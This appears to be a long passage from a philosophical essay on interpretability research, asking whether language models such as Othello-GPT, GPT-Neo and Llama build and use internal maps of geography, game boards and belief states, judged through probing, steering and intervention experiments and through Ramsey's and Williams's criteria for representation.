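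Chen and colleagues' main experiment had GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, complete sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of". They edited the twelfth-layer activation at the end of the city's name, taking 80 steps in one direction or the other. The last column of the table gives the average change in the model's raw score for the correct country, before the model converts scores into probabilities.

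| Direction | Accuracy | Correct country in top five | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | up 0.18 percentage points | up 0.35 percentage points | up 0.012 |
| Away from it | fell to nearly zero | fell to nearly zero | down 9.25 |

If the model's other scores had stayed the same, the first change would have raised the odds of the correct country by about 1%, and the second would have cut them by a factor of about 10,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains were tiny because the model was already doing about as well as it could, and they take the large losses as evidence that it uses spatial information.

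The losses have another possible explanation. An activation can move towards the true location only until the probe's error reaches its minimum, but it can move away indefinitely. After 80 steps it may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, and the model might then fail regardless of what the activation had represented. Moving activations equally far in random directions would be a good control, but Chen and colleagues don't report one for next-word prediction.

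They do report a control with random changes for a related experiment, in which they trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Random changes to the activations left the classifier's accuracy unchanged, while moving cities towards their true locations raised it and moving them away lowered it. They also moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its prediction. General damage to the activations would be unlikely to favour South America, so this is better evidence that the coordinates matter to later processing. However, the experiment tested a classifier that the researchers added, not the words that GPT-Neo produces.

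Williams considers this the right kind of experiment but has two reservations. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it named the true country, but training had rewarded the models only for predicting text. They also varied only the match with geography, so they couldn't tell whether changing the match with text statistics would have mattered more.

### Warsaw, Kraków and the measure of success

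Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people have heard the news, and most would still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A language model trained before the move does the same. That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name capitals, but it is still the best answer if the task is to predict what people write. Nothing inside the model has changed, so we can't determine from its activations which task it has.

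Whether an intervention improves a model can depend on the task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a researcher could edit a language model's internal link between countries and capitals so that it answers "Kraków". The edit would make the model a better source of facts but a worse predictor of text written before the move.

On Shea's view, a system's task depends on what helped to produce and preserve its dispositions. Frogs snap at any small black thing that flies past. They kept this disposition because such things were usually nutritious flies, so a frog that catches something that isn't food has failed. Williams applies the same reasoning to training. In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual token. If a false sentence is common in the text, training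 makes the model more likely to produce it. So the task of a model with only this training is to produce probable text, and "Warsaw" still counts as a success.

Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training of the language model. The people may be told to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. They mark down "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because it is false, whether or not people often write it. Williams concludes that such a model can acquire the task of giving true answers. After enough of this training, "Warsaw" would be an error even if most people still wrote it.

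This distinction probably makes little difference to Chen and colleagues' figures. "France" is both the true and the most probable completion of the sentence about Paris, and the same holds for most of the cities in their data, so switching to the other measure of success couldn't turn a fall to nearly zero into a good result. The distinction matters for places where the facts and the text disagree, which are also the places needed to tell whether the structure matches the world or the text.

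### Changing the two matches separately

Williams proposes changing the match with geography and the match with text statistics independently to see which change affects success more. If a model relies on the match with geography at some layer, improving that match should help more than improving the match with text statistics, and worsening it should do more harm.

This works only if the two structures differ somewhere. Williams points out that countries and capitals probably provide such cases, because people likely mention Australia with Sydney, and Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with their capitals. Suppose that the same step in the space of activations leads from "France" to "Paris" and from "Poland" to "Warsaw", but from "Australia" to somewhere between "Canberra" and "Sydney". A researcher could move the activation for "Australia" so that the step ends at "Canberra", which would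 improve the match with the facts, or at "Sydney", which would improve the match with the word counts, and then compare the effects on the model's answers.

A closer match with geography could improve a model's text prediction more than a closer match with word counts. People who write "the capital of Australia is" presumably go on to write "Canberra" more often than "Sydney", even if "Australia" and "Sydney" appear together more often overall. The measure of success depends on training, but it doesn't determine which match produces the success. A model with only pre-training might exploit the match with geography, and one trained with human feedback might still rely mainly on word counts.

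The experiment would be difficult to interpret. Changes to the two matches need to be of comparable size, and moving every activation the same distance is only one way to compare them. A model that already does well may have little room to improve, as was apparently true of GPT-Neo. The comparison might then depend on drops in performance, which could result from general damage to the model. Random changes of the same size would help to rule this out.

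A more serious problem is that "text statistics" could refer to many different structures. Suppose a researcher uses counts of word pairs, but the model relies on subtler patterns across whole paragraphs. If those patterns resemble geography more closely than the pair counts do, improving the match with geography would help the model more than improving the match with the counts, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model relies on geography. The experiment can show that geography explains the model's success better than a particular statistic, but a convincing case for content realism would need geography to explain that success better than the best statistics anyone can propose.

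The questions also need to depend on relations between places. Williams stresses that exploiting a structure requires sensitivity to relations between activations. GPT-Neo could name each city's country by checking which region the city's activation was in, without comparing two cities. The rat needs the relations between places to find a short route. Researchers might run a comparable test on a language model by asking it which of two cities is closer to a third and checking whether its answers follow the edited distances.

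### Can a text-only model have a task about places?

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on desert islands. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of them. When the other writes about coconuts, the octopus sends a sensible reply, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

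Structural accounts seem to avoid this problem, since an internal map can match places without any direct contact with them. But Williams's condition of success relevance raises it again. If a model's whole task is to turn text into other text, cities may seem as irrelevant to its success as asteroids are to the frog's.

One reply is that a match with the world can explain success at a task that is only about text. Williams imagines a prompt that calls for text in the style of someone who is bad at geography. A model might first work out a country's actual capital and then change its answer to a mistake such a person would make. The final output is judged only as text, but the intermediate step works because it matches the facts. An internal map could also help a model predict sentences about routes or distances between towns that the training text never mentions together. These examples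 show that a text-only model could exploit a match with geography, but not that any model does, because a model might go straight from word statistics to an answer.

Another reply is that a model's states may carry information about things indirectly, because the states correlate with words and words correlate with things. Williams doubts that this is enough, because people so often talk about what is absent, past or fictional.

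Coelho Mollo and Millière rely instead on human feedback, which they think connects some text-only models to the world in the right way. They think giving a model images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient. People reward answers they believe, and their beliefs about capitals usually depend on the facts. A critic might object that this link is imperfect, since someone who had missed the news about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". But the frog's disposition to snap at black specks also arose from an imperfect link between specks and food. If an imperfect link is enough for the frog, it's hard to see why it wouldn't be enough here.

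However, this reply doesn't cover the models in which these researchers found maps. Gurnee and Tegmark probed the base versions of Llama-2, and neither of Chen and colleagues' models was trained on human feedback. If the maps in those models are about places, it must be because a match with geography helps the models predict text, and neither study compared that match with a match with patterns in the text.

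## Whether the model uses the structure: William Ramsey's test

Othello avoids one difficulty with geography. People write false things about Australia's capital, but every game in Othello-GPT's synthetic training data obeys the rules, so predicting the data well is nearly the same as getting the facts right. We can therefore ask more directly whether the network uses an internal board. William Ramsey would want to know whether it uses the board as a whole or only separate facts about squares.

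### Detectors and maps

To meet Ramsey's job description challenge, a state must do more than correlate with something outside the system and cause the right behaviour. A gun's firing pin does both. It moves when someone pulls the trigger, so it carries information about the trigger, and its movement sets off the round. But nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. We can explain everything it does by treating it as one link in a causal chain.

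Ramsey takes the same view of detectors, such as neurons that respond to edges, and of most hidden units in the neural networks of the time. Fred Dretske had proposed that a detector becomes a representation if it acquires its role in a system because of what it indicates. Ramsey replies that a system can recruit a state because the state responds to some condition, and then use it merely as a relay. For example, gunmakers include a firing pin because it responds to the trigger, but the pin is only a relay between the trigger and the cartridge.

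Ramsey does accept internal models as representations. Someone who plans a walk with a street map traces a path on paper, and the plan works because the lines on the map are related to one another as the streets are. Each line stands for a street because of its place in the whole map. If we stopped thinking of the lines as standing for streets, we could no longer explain why tracing them helps anyone get around.

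By this standard, a state that switches on when the disc on E6 is "mine" is no more a representation than a firing pin is. The accuracy of 64 probes, one per square, might show only that Othello-GPT has 64 detectors. Adjacency and lines of discs are relations between squares. To have an internal map of the board, the network would need to use these relations, and a probe for a single square can't show whether it does.

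### A difference of degree

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between detectors and internal models is sharp. Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that many detectors meet Ramsey's own criteria for an internal model, and Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2021 that the two differ only in degree. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so its positions have the same order as the temperatures, which is a very simple structural match.

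But an ordinary thermostat hardly uses the match between the strip's positions and the room's temperatures. It switches the heating on at one position, and the order of the other positions makes little difference. A heater whose output rose as the room got colder would use much more of the order. So even if detectors and maps differ only in degree, we can still ask how many of the relations among a system's states contribute to its success.

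Poldrack argues in *The physics of representation* that artificial neural networks pass Ramsey's test. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are too many possible images of that size for any system to learn a separate response to each. He concludes that any system that copes with new situations must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world.

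The same reasoning applies to Othello. Sixty-four squares with three possible states each have about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements. Many of these can't occur in a game, but a network with 25 million weights still could not store a response to each of the rest, so it must be exploiting some regularity. However, a set of rules about short lines of squares would also avoid the need to store a response to every arrangement, because each rule ignores most of the board. A giant lookup table is therefore implausible, but the network could still have either a map or many detectors.

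### Editing the board

Interventions show that the states of the squares at least affect the output. Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT part of a game and chose one square to change. They adjusted the activation in small steps until their non-linear probe's output matched the altered board, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on that board. For a board with eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the legal moves missing from that list and the illegal moves in it.

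Editing one layer wasn't enough. In one example, the researchers changed the disc on C4, but the probe's output at the next layer reverted to the original disc, probably because later layers still receive unedited information from earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point onwards.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the step-by-step adjustment with a single addition, x + αv, where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square and α scales it. The table gives the average number of errors per position, measured against the altered board.

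| Study and edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that it cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues, positions after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Nanda and colleagues, undoing the latest flip of one disc | 1.69 | 0.49 |

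No game in the training data could have produced the unreachable boards, so the network can't have memorised which moves follow them. Its predictions for these boards were still almost entirely correct, which suggests that it works out legal moves from the states of the squares. But detectors could explain this too. A rule such as "C1 is a legal move if C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine" works equally well whether or not the rest of the board could occur in a real game.

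The effects of the edits also depend on how squares are related. Suppose A1 is empty, your discs are on B1 and C1, and mine is on D1. I can play A1, because this traps both your discs. If B1 becomes mine, the line no longer traps anything. If C1 becomes mine instead, A1 remains legal, because B1 is still trapped between A1 and C1. Li and colleagues observed this pattern when they edited one square at a time and measured the effect on the network's top prediction. When a move trapped several discs in a line, only the disc next to the played square affected the prediction. If two different lines made the same move legal, breaking one line didn't eliminate the prediction.

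The network combines the squares in the way that Othello requires, but this doesn't show that it computes a complete board first. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which applying the network's final output step gave the right moves. From about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal.

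Edits to the board still worked in these later positions, as the table shows. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, and a crude rule about an empty square's surroundings could often be enough.

The last row of the table is about how the board changes from one move to the next. Nanda and colleagues chose a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the probe's direction for "flipped" from the network's activations. The network then mostly predicted moves as if the disc had kept its old owner. Eight layers can't carry out up to 60 updates one after another, so this result can't mean that the network replays the game internally as a person would with a real board. If the network has a model of the board, it must compute much of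 each position in parallel.

### Rules for particular lines

To examine how individual neurons combine information about squares, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict each neuron's activity. The questions could be about what was on a square, whether the latest move had flipped the piece there, or whether someone had just played there. Trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

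Many of these neurons respond to one way of making a particular move legal, such as a diagonal that ends at that move's square. To test whether the network uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues picked two lines of three squares for each possible move, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They turned off the neurons whose trees responded to one line, then compared positions in which only that line made the move legal with positions in which only the other line did. The table gives the share of positions in which the move's probability collapsed, for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block.

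| Probability fell below | Line the neurons respond to | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own line. The contrast was weaker when the researchers included the squares near the centre, where the neurons' roles seem to overlap more. Even away from the centre, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms that their method missed.

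In a separate experiment, they replaced whole groups of rule-like neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons caused accuracy to drop sharply. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

The trees may also miss some rules because they are short. A line that traps k discs involves k + 2 conditions: an empty square, k of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. Four questions can check all the conditions for a line that traps one or two discs, but not for a longer one.

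These results fit the idea that Othello-GPT relies heavily on local rules. Someone who understands Othello applies one rule about lines anywhere on the board, but the network seems to have learned many versions of the rule separately, each tied to particular squares. It has enough neurons to do this. A single line can make a move legal in only 960 ways, counting every playable square, every direction and every number of trapped discs that fits on the board, and one layer has more than twice that many neurons. Singh and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Jennifer Lin and others, whose title says that the network learned "a bag of heuristics". One neuron in that study helps update the owners of B4, C4 and D4 when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

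A defender of the map can reply that the relations between squares lie in the network's wiring. Layer 5 has neurons that read C1, D2 and E3 together because those squares form a line. If they combined randomly chosen squares, the network would predict illegal moves. The network's success therefore depends on a match between the squares it combines and the lines on the board. The rat's place cells also rely on their connections, since cells for neighbouring places don't have to be neighbours in the brain, as Poldrack points out.

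Ramsey would probably not accept this reply. He argues in *Representation Reconsidered* that connection weights don't become representations just because they dispose a network to behave appropriately. Also, if the rat really plans routes offline, it uses its connections much as a person uses a map to trace alternative paths, whereas Othello-GPT's line neurons simply respond when their conditions hold. The network is closer to a map than 64 unconnected detectors would be, because its success depends on many specific relations between squares. But nobody has shown that it has a general relation of "being in line with" that it applies to all the squares.

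### The grid of probe directions

The best evidence for something more like a map may be the arrangement of the probe directions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, plotted the directions of Nanda and colleagues' layer 7 linear probes in two dimensions. The directions for neighbouring squares lay next to each other, and the rows and columns formed roughly straight lines. The grid was clearer than the curved one Li and colleagues found in 2022.

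Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with an ordinary computer program, which might store one square at memory address 1000 and its neighbour at address 5000, then use explicit rules to work out which squares are adjacent. Othello-GPT could have scattered its directions in the same way, but it didn't. Beckmann and Queloz take this as preliminary evidence that the network's internal structure mirrors the board.

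However, they did not test whether the network uses the grid, and an untrained network yields a rough grid too. Li and colleagues suggest that the grid reflects correlations between neighbouring squares. A move changes several discs in a row, so neighbouring squares often change together. Probes for two correlated squares may have similar weights for that reason alone. A probe's weights also don't reveal how the activations are arranged, as the three-square strip showed and as Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues also stress in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026).

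The grid would pass Ramsey's test if some later computation depended on the nearness of two directions. It's hard to see what computation of legal moves would do this. If the directions for D4 and D5 overlap, a neuron that reads D4 also picks up a little of D5, which interferes when legality depends on the exact state of each. The interference seems to be small, since pushing one square's direction leaves only 0.10 errors per position, and large side effects on neighbouring squares would presumably have caused more. Control of a whole region matters for playing well, and the overlap might be more useful to a neuron that responds to it. The championship version of Othello-GPT does respond to many squares that have no bearing on legality, but this doesn't show that it uses the nearness of their directions.

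To settle whether the model uses the structure, an experiment would have to change how close two squares' directions are while keeping each square readable by the later layers, then check whether the predictions get worse. Flipping a disc doesn't do this, because it changes what is on a square but not how close the squares' directions are.

### Steering along a curve

Some recent experiments test the arrangement of activations more directly. They use values with a natural order, such as days of the week, and gradually move an activation from one value to another, which is called steering. The usual method moves in a straight line from activation h₀ to h₁, so the activation a fraction t of the way along is (1 − t)h₀ + th₁. If the activations for the values in between lie on a curve, the straight line misses them.

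If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is near the centre, about 0.8 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.2 from Saturday, the farthest day. The midpoint of the shorter arc from Monday to Thursday is between Tuesday and Wednesday, about 0.4 from each.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried both routes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for all the questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, which also form a loop because the model gives most of its probability to one day and much of the rest to the days on either side.

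Moving along the first curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday the most likely answer, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes words that weren't days became more likely than any single day. Results were similar for months, letters and ages. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the curve of outputs.

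| Task | Distance along the curve of activations | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations in the middle column are weaker evidence than they look. If both curves pass through the days in the same order and at roughly even steps, the distance between two days on either curve depends mostly on how many days separate them, so the two sets of distances will agree. The ordered answers have a similar explanation. Each average comes from questions with the same answer, so an activation placed there should produce that answer, and a path through the averages will produce the answers in the order it reaches them. The outputs between the averages are more informative because they blend neighbouring days without jumping to a distant one.

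Wurgaft and colleagues measure how natural a path is by its "energy", which *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) defines as the integral, along the path, of the distance from each output to the curve of outputs that the model produces without intervention. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for changes to the activations that would keep the outputs on their natural curve. The resulting path followed the curve of activations. This is stronger evidence that the curve of activations matters, because the search aimed only at natural outputs.

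Sarfati and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model a long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its predictions for the next number came to match the list's average and spread (standard deviation). They then steered activations from lists with an average of 300 towards those from lists with an average of 700, both with a spread of 100. When they steered along a straight line, the predicted average moved to 500 as intended, but the spread grew a lot as well. Blending the two original bell curves would have roughly this effect, since an equal mixture of them has an average of 500 and a spread of about 224. Steering along the curve of intermediate activations kept the spread much closer to 100.

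For example, researchers at Goodfire, the company where much of this work took place, trained a network to predict the next frame of a simple simulation in which a car drives between two hills. The activations for different positions of the car lie along a winding curve. Moving the activations along this curve made the car move smoothly over the hills in the predicted frame. Moving them in a straight line between two positions garbled the picture or made the car jump to another place, apparently because the line crossed a distant part of the curve.

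These experiments show that the activations have an order independent of the probe. It is less clear whether the model uses this order. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it has probably computed the answer by layer 28, and Sarfati and colleagues steered activations from the last layer. In both cases, little or no computation remains that could compare one day or one average with another. The curve might just be a row of states that each lead to their own output. The car is a better case, because the network still has to combine the car's position with its momentum and the driver's action.

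A more demanding test of sensitivity to relations would be to move the activation for the starting day before the model does the sum. If we shifted "Monday" two steps around the circle, a model that used the circle to count should answer "four days after Monday" with Sunday instead of Friday. This result alone would not be decisive, because a model with a separate rule for each starting day would give the same answer. We would also want to test whether the model counted correctly from points between the days, where no such rule would apply.

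### Edits that activate a dormant pathway

Any of these edits could mislead us by making the network do something it doesn't normally do. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how this can happen even when the edit seems to control exactly the fact it is meant to control.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 when the disc on E6 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, though later layers would respond if it changed. The network gets its information about E6 from elsewhere. A researcher tests the diagonal direction, which gives both numbers equal weight, by swapping the activation's position along that direction between two games.

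The activations are (1, 0) in the first game and (−1, 0) in the second, so the sums of their numbers are 1 and −1. The researcher moves the first activation along the diagonal until its sum matches the second one's, subtracting 1 from both numbers to get (0, −1). Because the second number is no longer 0, the later layers respond and the prediction changes. The first number carried the information about E6 without affecting anything, and the second had no effect until the edit changed it. The result misleadingly suggests that the network uses the diagonal direction to keep track of E6.

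One check is to split the direction into the part that can affect later layers and the part that can't, then swap each part separately. Here, swapping only the first number changes nothing downstream, and swapping only the second replaces 0 with 0. If an effect disappears when we swap only the part that can affect later layers, we should suspect a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in a real language model. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that the same criterion would rule out some explanations that seem good, so failing the check doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong.

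The problem is most serious when researchers search for whichever direction has the largest effect on the output. Both Li et al. and Nanda et al. trained their probes only to read the board. A number that is always 0 doesn't help a probe do this, so training doesn't push the probe to include it. An accidental pathway would also be unlikely to produce almost exactly the right set of legal moves on a thousand different boards.

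Singh and colleagues ran an experiment that provides a further check, although they designed it to find out whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. They trained a linear probe for each square at the end of layer 5, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as no better than random guessing. In the example with two numbers, removing the diagonal would turn (1, 0) into (½, −½) and (−1, 0) into (−½, ½), and a new probe could still tell these apart. The fall to 33% therefore counts against the idea that the probe directions in Othello-GPT are such a mixture. It also makes it unlikely that the network reads the board from another linear copy at that layer, although a non-linear copy could have survived.

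Steering along a curve also reduces the risk, because it keeps the activation close to activations the model produces by itself. A number that is always 0 in normal use would stay at or near 0 along the curve, so the pathway would remain dormant.

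## Whether the same structure appears under other probes, models and tasks

Most of the evidence about Othello-GPT comes from a few trained networks and one family of probes, so its board-like structure could partly be a product of either. Structural realists about science, following Worrall, trust the parts of a theory that survive when physicists replace it. A realist about networks can similarly argue that a structure is less likely to be an artefact if it survives changes of probe, training run, network design and task. A structure that a probe creates should change when researchers use a different probe. One that depends on the network's random starting weights should change between training runs, and one that reflects a quirk of design should disappear in a network of another design. If the network has only learned tricks for one task, the structure should be of little use in another.

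The analogy with theory change is closest when only the probe changes. Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories were about the same light, and two probes can be applied to the same activations. Two networks, however, are different objects, and one might have a structure that the other lacks, so disagreement between them doesn't refute realism about either. Agreement counts for more, but only if the changes are independent, since ten linear probes trained on the same labels are hardly better evidence than one.

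### Seven models of Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models (GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on lists of Othello moves. After training on the full synthetic set of almost 24 million games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is surprising if the models track the board well, because a legal move leads to another legal position.

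The seventh number in a GPT-2 activation has no particular counterpart in Bart, so comparing the models' activations requires a way to match them. Yuan and Søgaard gave two models the same games and looked for a matrix that turned one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Their method, Procrustes alignment, normally permits only rotations and reflections, which preserve distances. A good match would therefore be evidence that the distances between activations are similar in both models, which the accuracy of a linear probe can't show.

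They aligned the activations in two ways. The supervised version used known pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version inferred the pairs from the overall arrangement of the activations, much as Carnap proposed to identify the stations on an unlabelled railway map. The table gives the average cosine similarity after alignment for synthetic games. A value of 100% means that the matched activations point in exactly the same direction.

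| Models | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Bart | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Bart and T5 | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Bart and Mistral | 79.1% | 97.2% |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | 80.1% | 84.9% |

These comparisons used no board labels, so the objection that the researcher puts the board into the result doesn't apply. But it's unclear whether the models share a representation of the board. A model produces its predictions at the final layer, so two models that predict similar moves might have similar final layers even if neither tracks a board.

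The models in the table were also the less accurate versions, which Yuan and Søgaard had trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic data, these models still predicted an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time, so the similarity between them can't be put down to their having reliably learned Othello.

Some of the scores are also puzzling. The unsupervised method had less information but did much better for Bart and Mistral, perhaps because an activation scores well if it resembles any of the other model's activations, even one for a different position. LLaMA-2 and Mistral had the lowest scores despite their very similar designs. A comparison with mismatched positions would show how much similarity to expect by default. The study makes it somewhat more likely that networks of different designs arrange Othello games in similar ways, but it adds little evidence that they share a representation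 of the board.

### Convergence and shared data

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, their representations become more alike in which items are close together and which are far apart. They suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, the structure is stable across kinds of data as well as model designs, since the vision models learn from images and the language models from text.

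A sceptic can reply that the data are not independent. People often choose to photograph and write about the same things, so networks trained on photographs and text could agree because they learned the same human habits. The dependence is even clearer for the Othello models, which all learned from the same collection of games.

Shared data is a good objection to the claim that the common structure is the structure of reality, but it doesn't count against structural realism about the networks, because two networks can have the same arrangement even if the data caused it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) similarly accepts that different systems share structure but rejects the claim that it reflects an underlying reality.

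Other critics question how much agreement there is. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better performance is linked to greater similarity on only one measure, which checks whether two models give each item the same nearest neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a technical challenge by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), and concludes that some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which larger models leave more room for. These criticisms bear on structural realism because they suggest that the stability comes partly from the way similarity is measured.

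### A geometry derived in advance

Newman's construction and that of Sutter and colleagues both use a matching chosen after seeing the structure to be matched. Deriving the structure from theory and then finding it in a network would be more impressive. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, for networks trained on the output of simple machines called hidden Markov models.

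A hidden Markov model has a few internal states. At each step it prints a symbol and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the symbols. One of Shai and colleagues' examples prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started gives each of the three states a probability of ⅓. If the observer then sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random digit, which is 1 only half the time. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, so the observer should now give a probability of ⅔ to the next digit being random and ⅓ to it being the fixed 0.

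These probabilities are the observer's belief state. In general, the current belief state is a row of probabilities, η, and the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of printing x while moving from each state to each other state. After seeing x, the new belief state is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

To predict well, a network must track more than the odds for the next digit. After "01", the observer knows that the next digit is random. After "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit is 0 half the time in both cases, but the digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A network that treated the two cases alike would predict that later digit less accurately.

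If a machine has three hidden states, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, which specify a point in a triangle. In a machine called Mess3, each symbol moves every point into a smaller region of the triangle. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated the fractal from the machine alone. They then trained a small transformer, whose activations have 64 numbers, on Mess3's output and fitted a linear map from activations to belief states. The mapped points formed the predicted fractal.

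The shape emerged gradually during training, so the network's design didn't produce it automatically. It also appeared when a map fitted on 20% of the inputs was tested on the rest. A map fitted after shuffling the belief states among the inputs sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

For Mess3, however, the belief state can be calculated as a weighted sum of the next-symbol probabilities, so the fractal could appear only because the network predicts the next symbol well. A better test uses another machine, which prints two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's decoded belief states matched the theoretical distances closely (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

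But this geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations from all the layers into one list, not in any single layer. The best reason for using linear probes was that the next layer could read the same weighted sums, and that reason doesn't apply here because no layer reads all the others at once. The structure can be calculated from the activations, but this result gives less reason to think that the network has it in usable form.

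Shai and colleagues also mention a network with hand-set weights that solved the same task perfectly without a linear arrangement of belief states. This bears on the deflationist's argument that structure follows from correct behaviour, because two networks can behave equally well while only one has the linear geometry. We therefore learn something from finding that geometry that we couldn't learn from the behaviour alone.

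### Later tests of belief states

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which, unlike transformers, read their input one symbol at a time. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest replication, reported in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They used six existing language models without further training, giving them long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models (30 designed for the study) and looking for belief states in the activations. Peak R² on held-out positions ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

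In one of these models, each activation has 4,096 numbers and the probes trained on only 1,000 positions, so only the held-out scores are informative. When the labels were shuffled, the held-out scores were extremely low. Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations, which Shai and colleagues hadn't done. Moving an activation to a chosen belief state shifted the model's predictions towards those implied by that state, but inserting random belief states didn't have this effect.

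The high scores partly reflect simpler information. For three of the four families of machine, probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each symbol depended at most on the previous one. The researchers had selected machines that the models could predict well. It is still unclear whether the edited information affects predictions beyond the next symbol. The replication shares two authors with the original study, so it isn't fully independent.

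The structure has appeared across different networks and machines, but its existence outside artificial sequences is mostly conjecture. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that success on artificial sequences doesn't show that models track belief states in natural language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such geometries in a large pretrained model, but both prediction and intervention supported the interpretation in only one cluster.

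Shai and colleagues think their theory explains Othello-GPT as well. In Othello the board determines which moves can follow, so an ideal predictor's belief states correspond to boards. Representing these belief states in full would take one dimension for every possible board, far more than any network has, so the network would have to compress them. Labelling each of the 64 squares separately is one way to do this, though the theory doesn't predict that the network would use this method.

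### Taxi routes and detours

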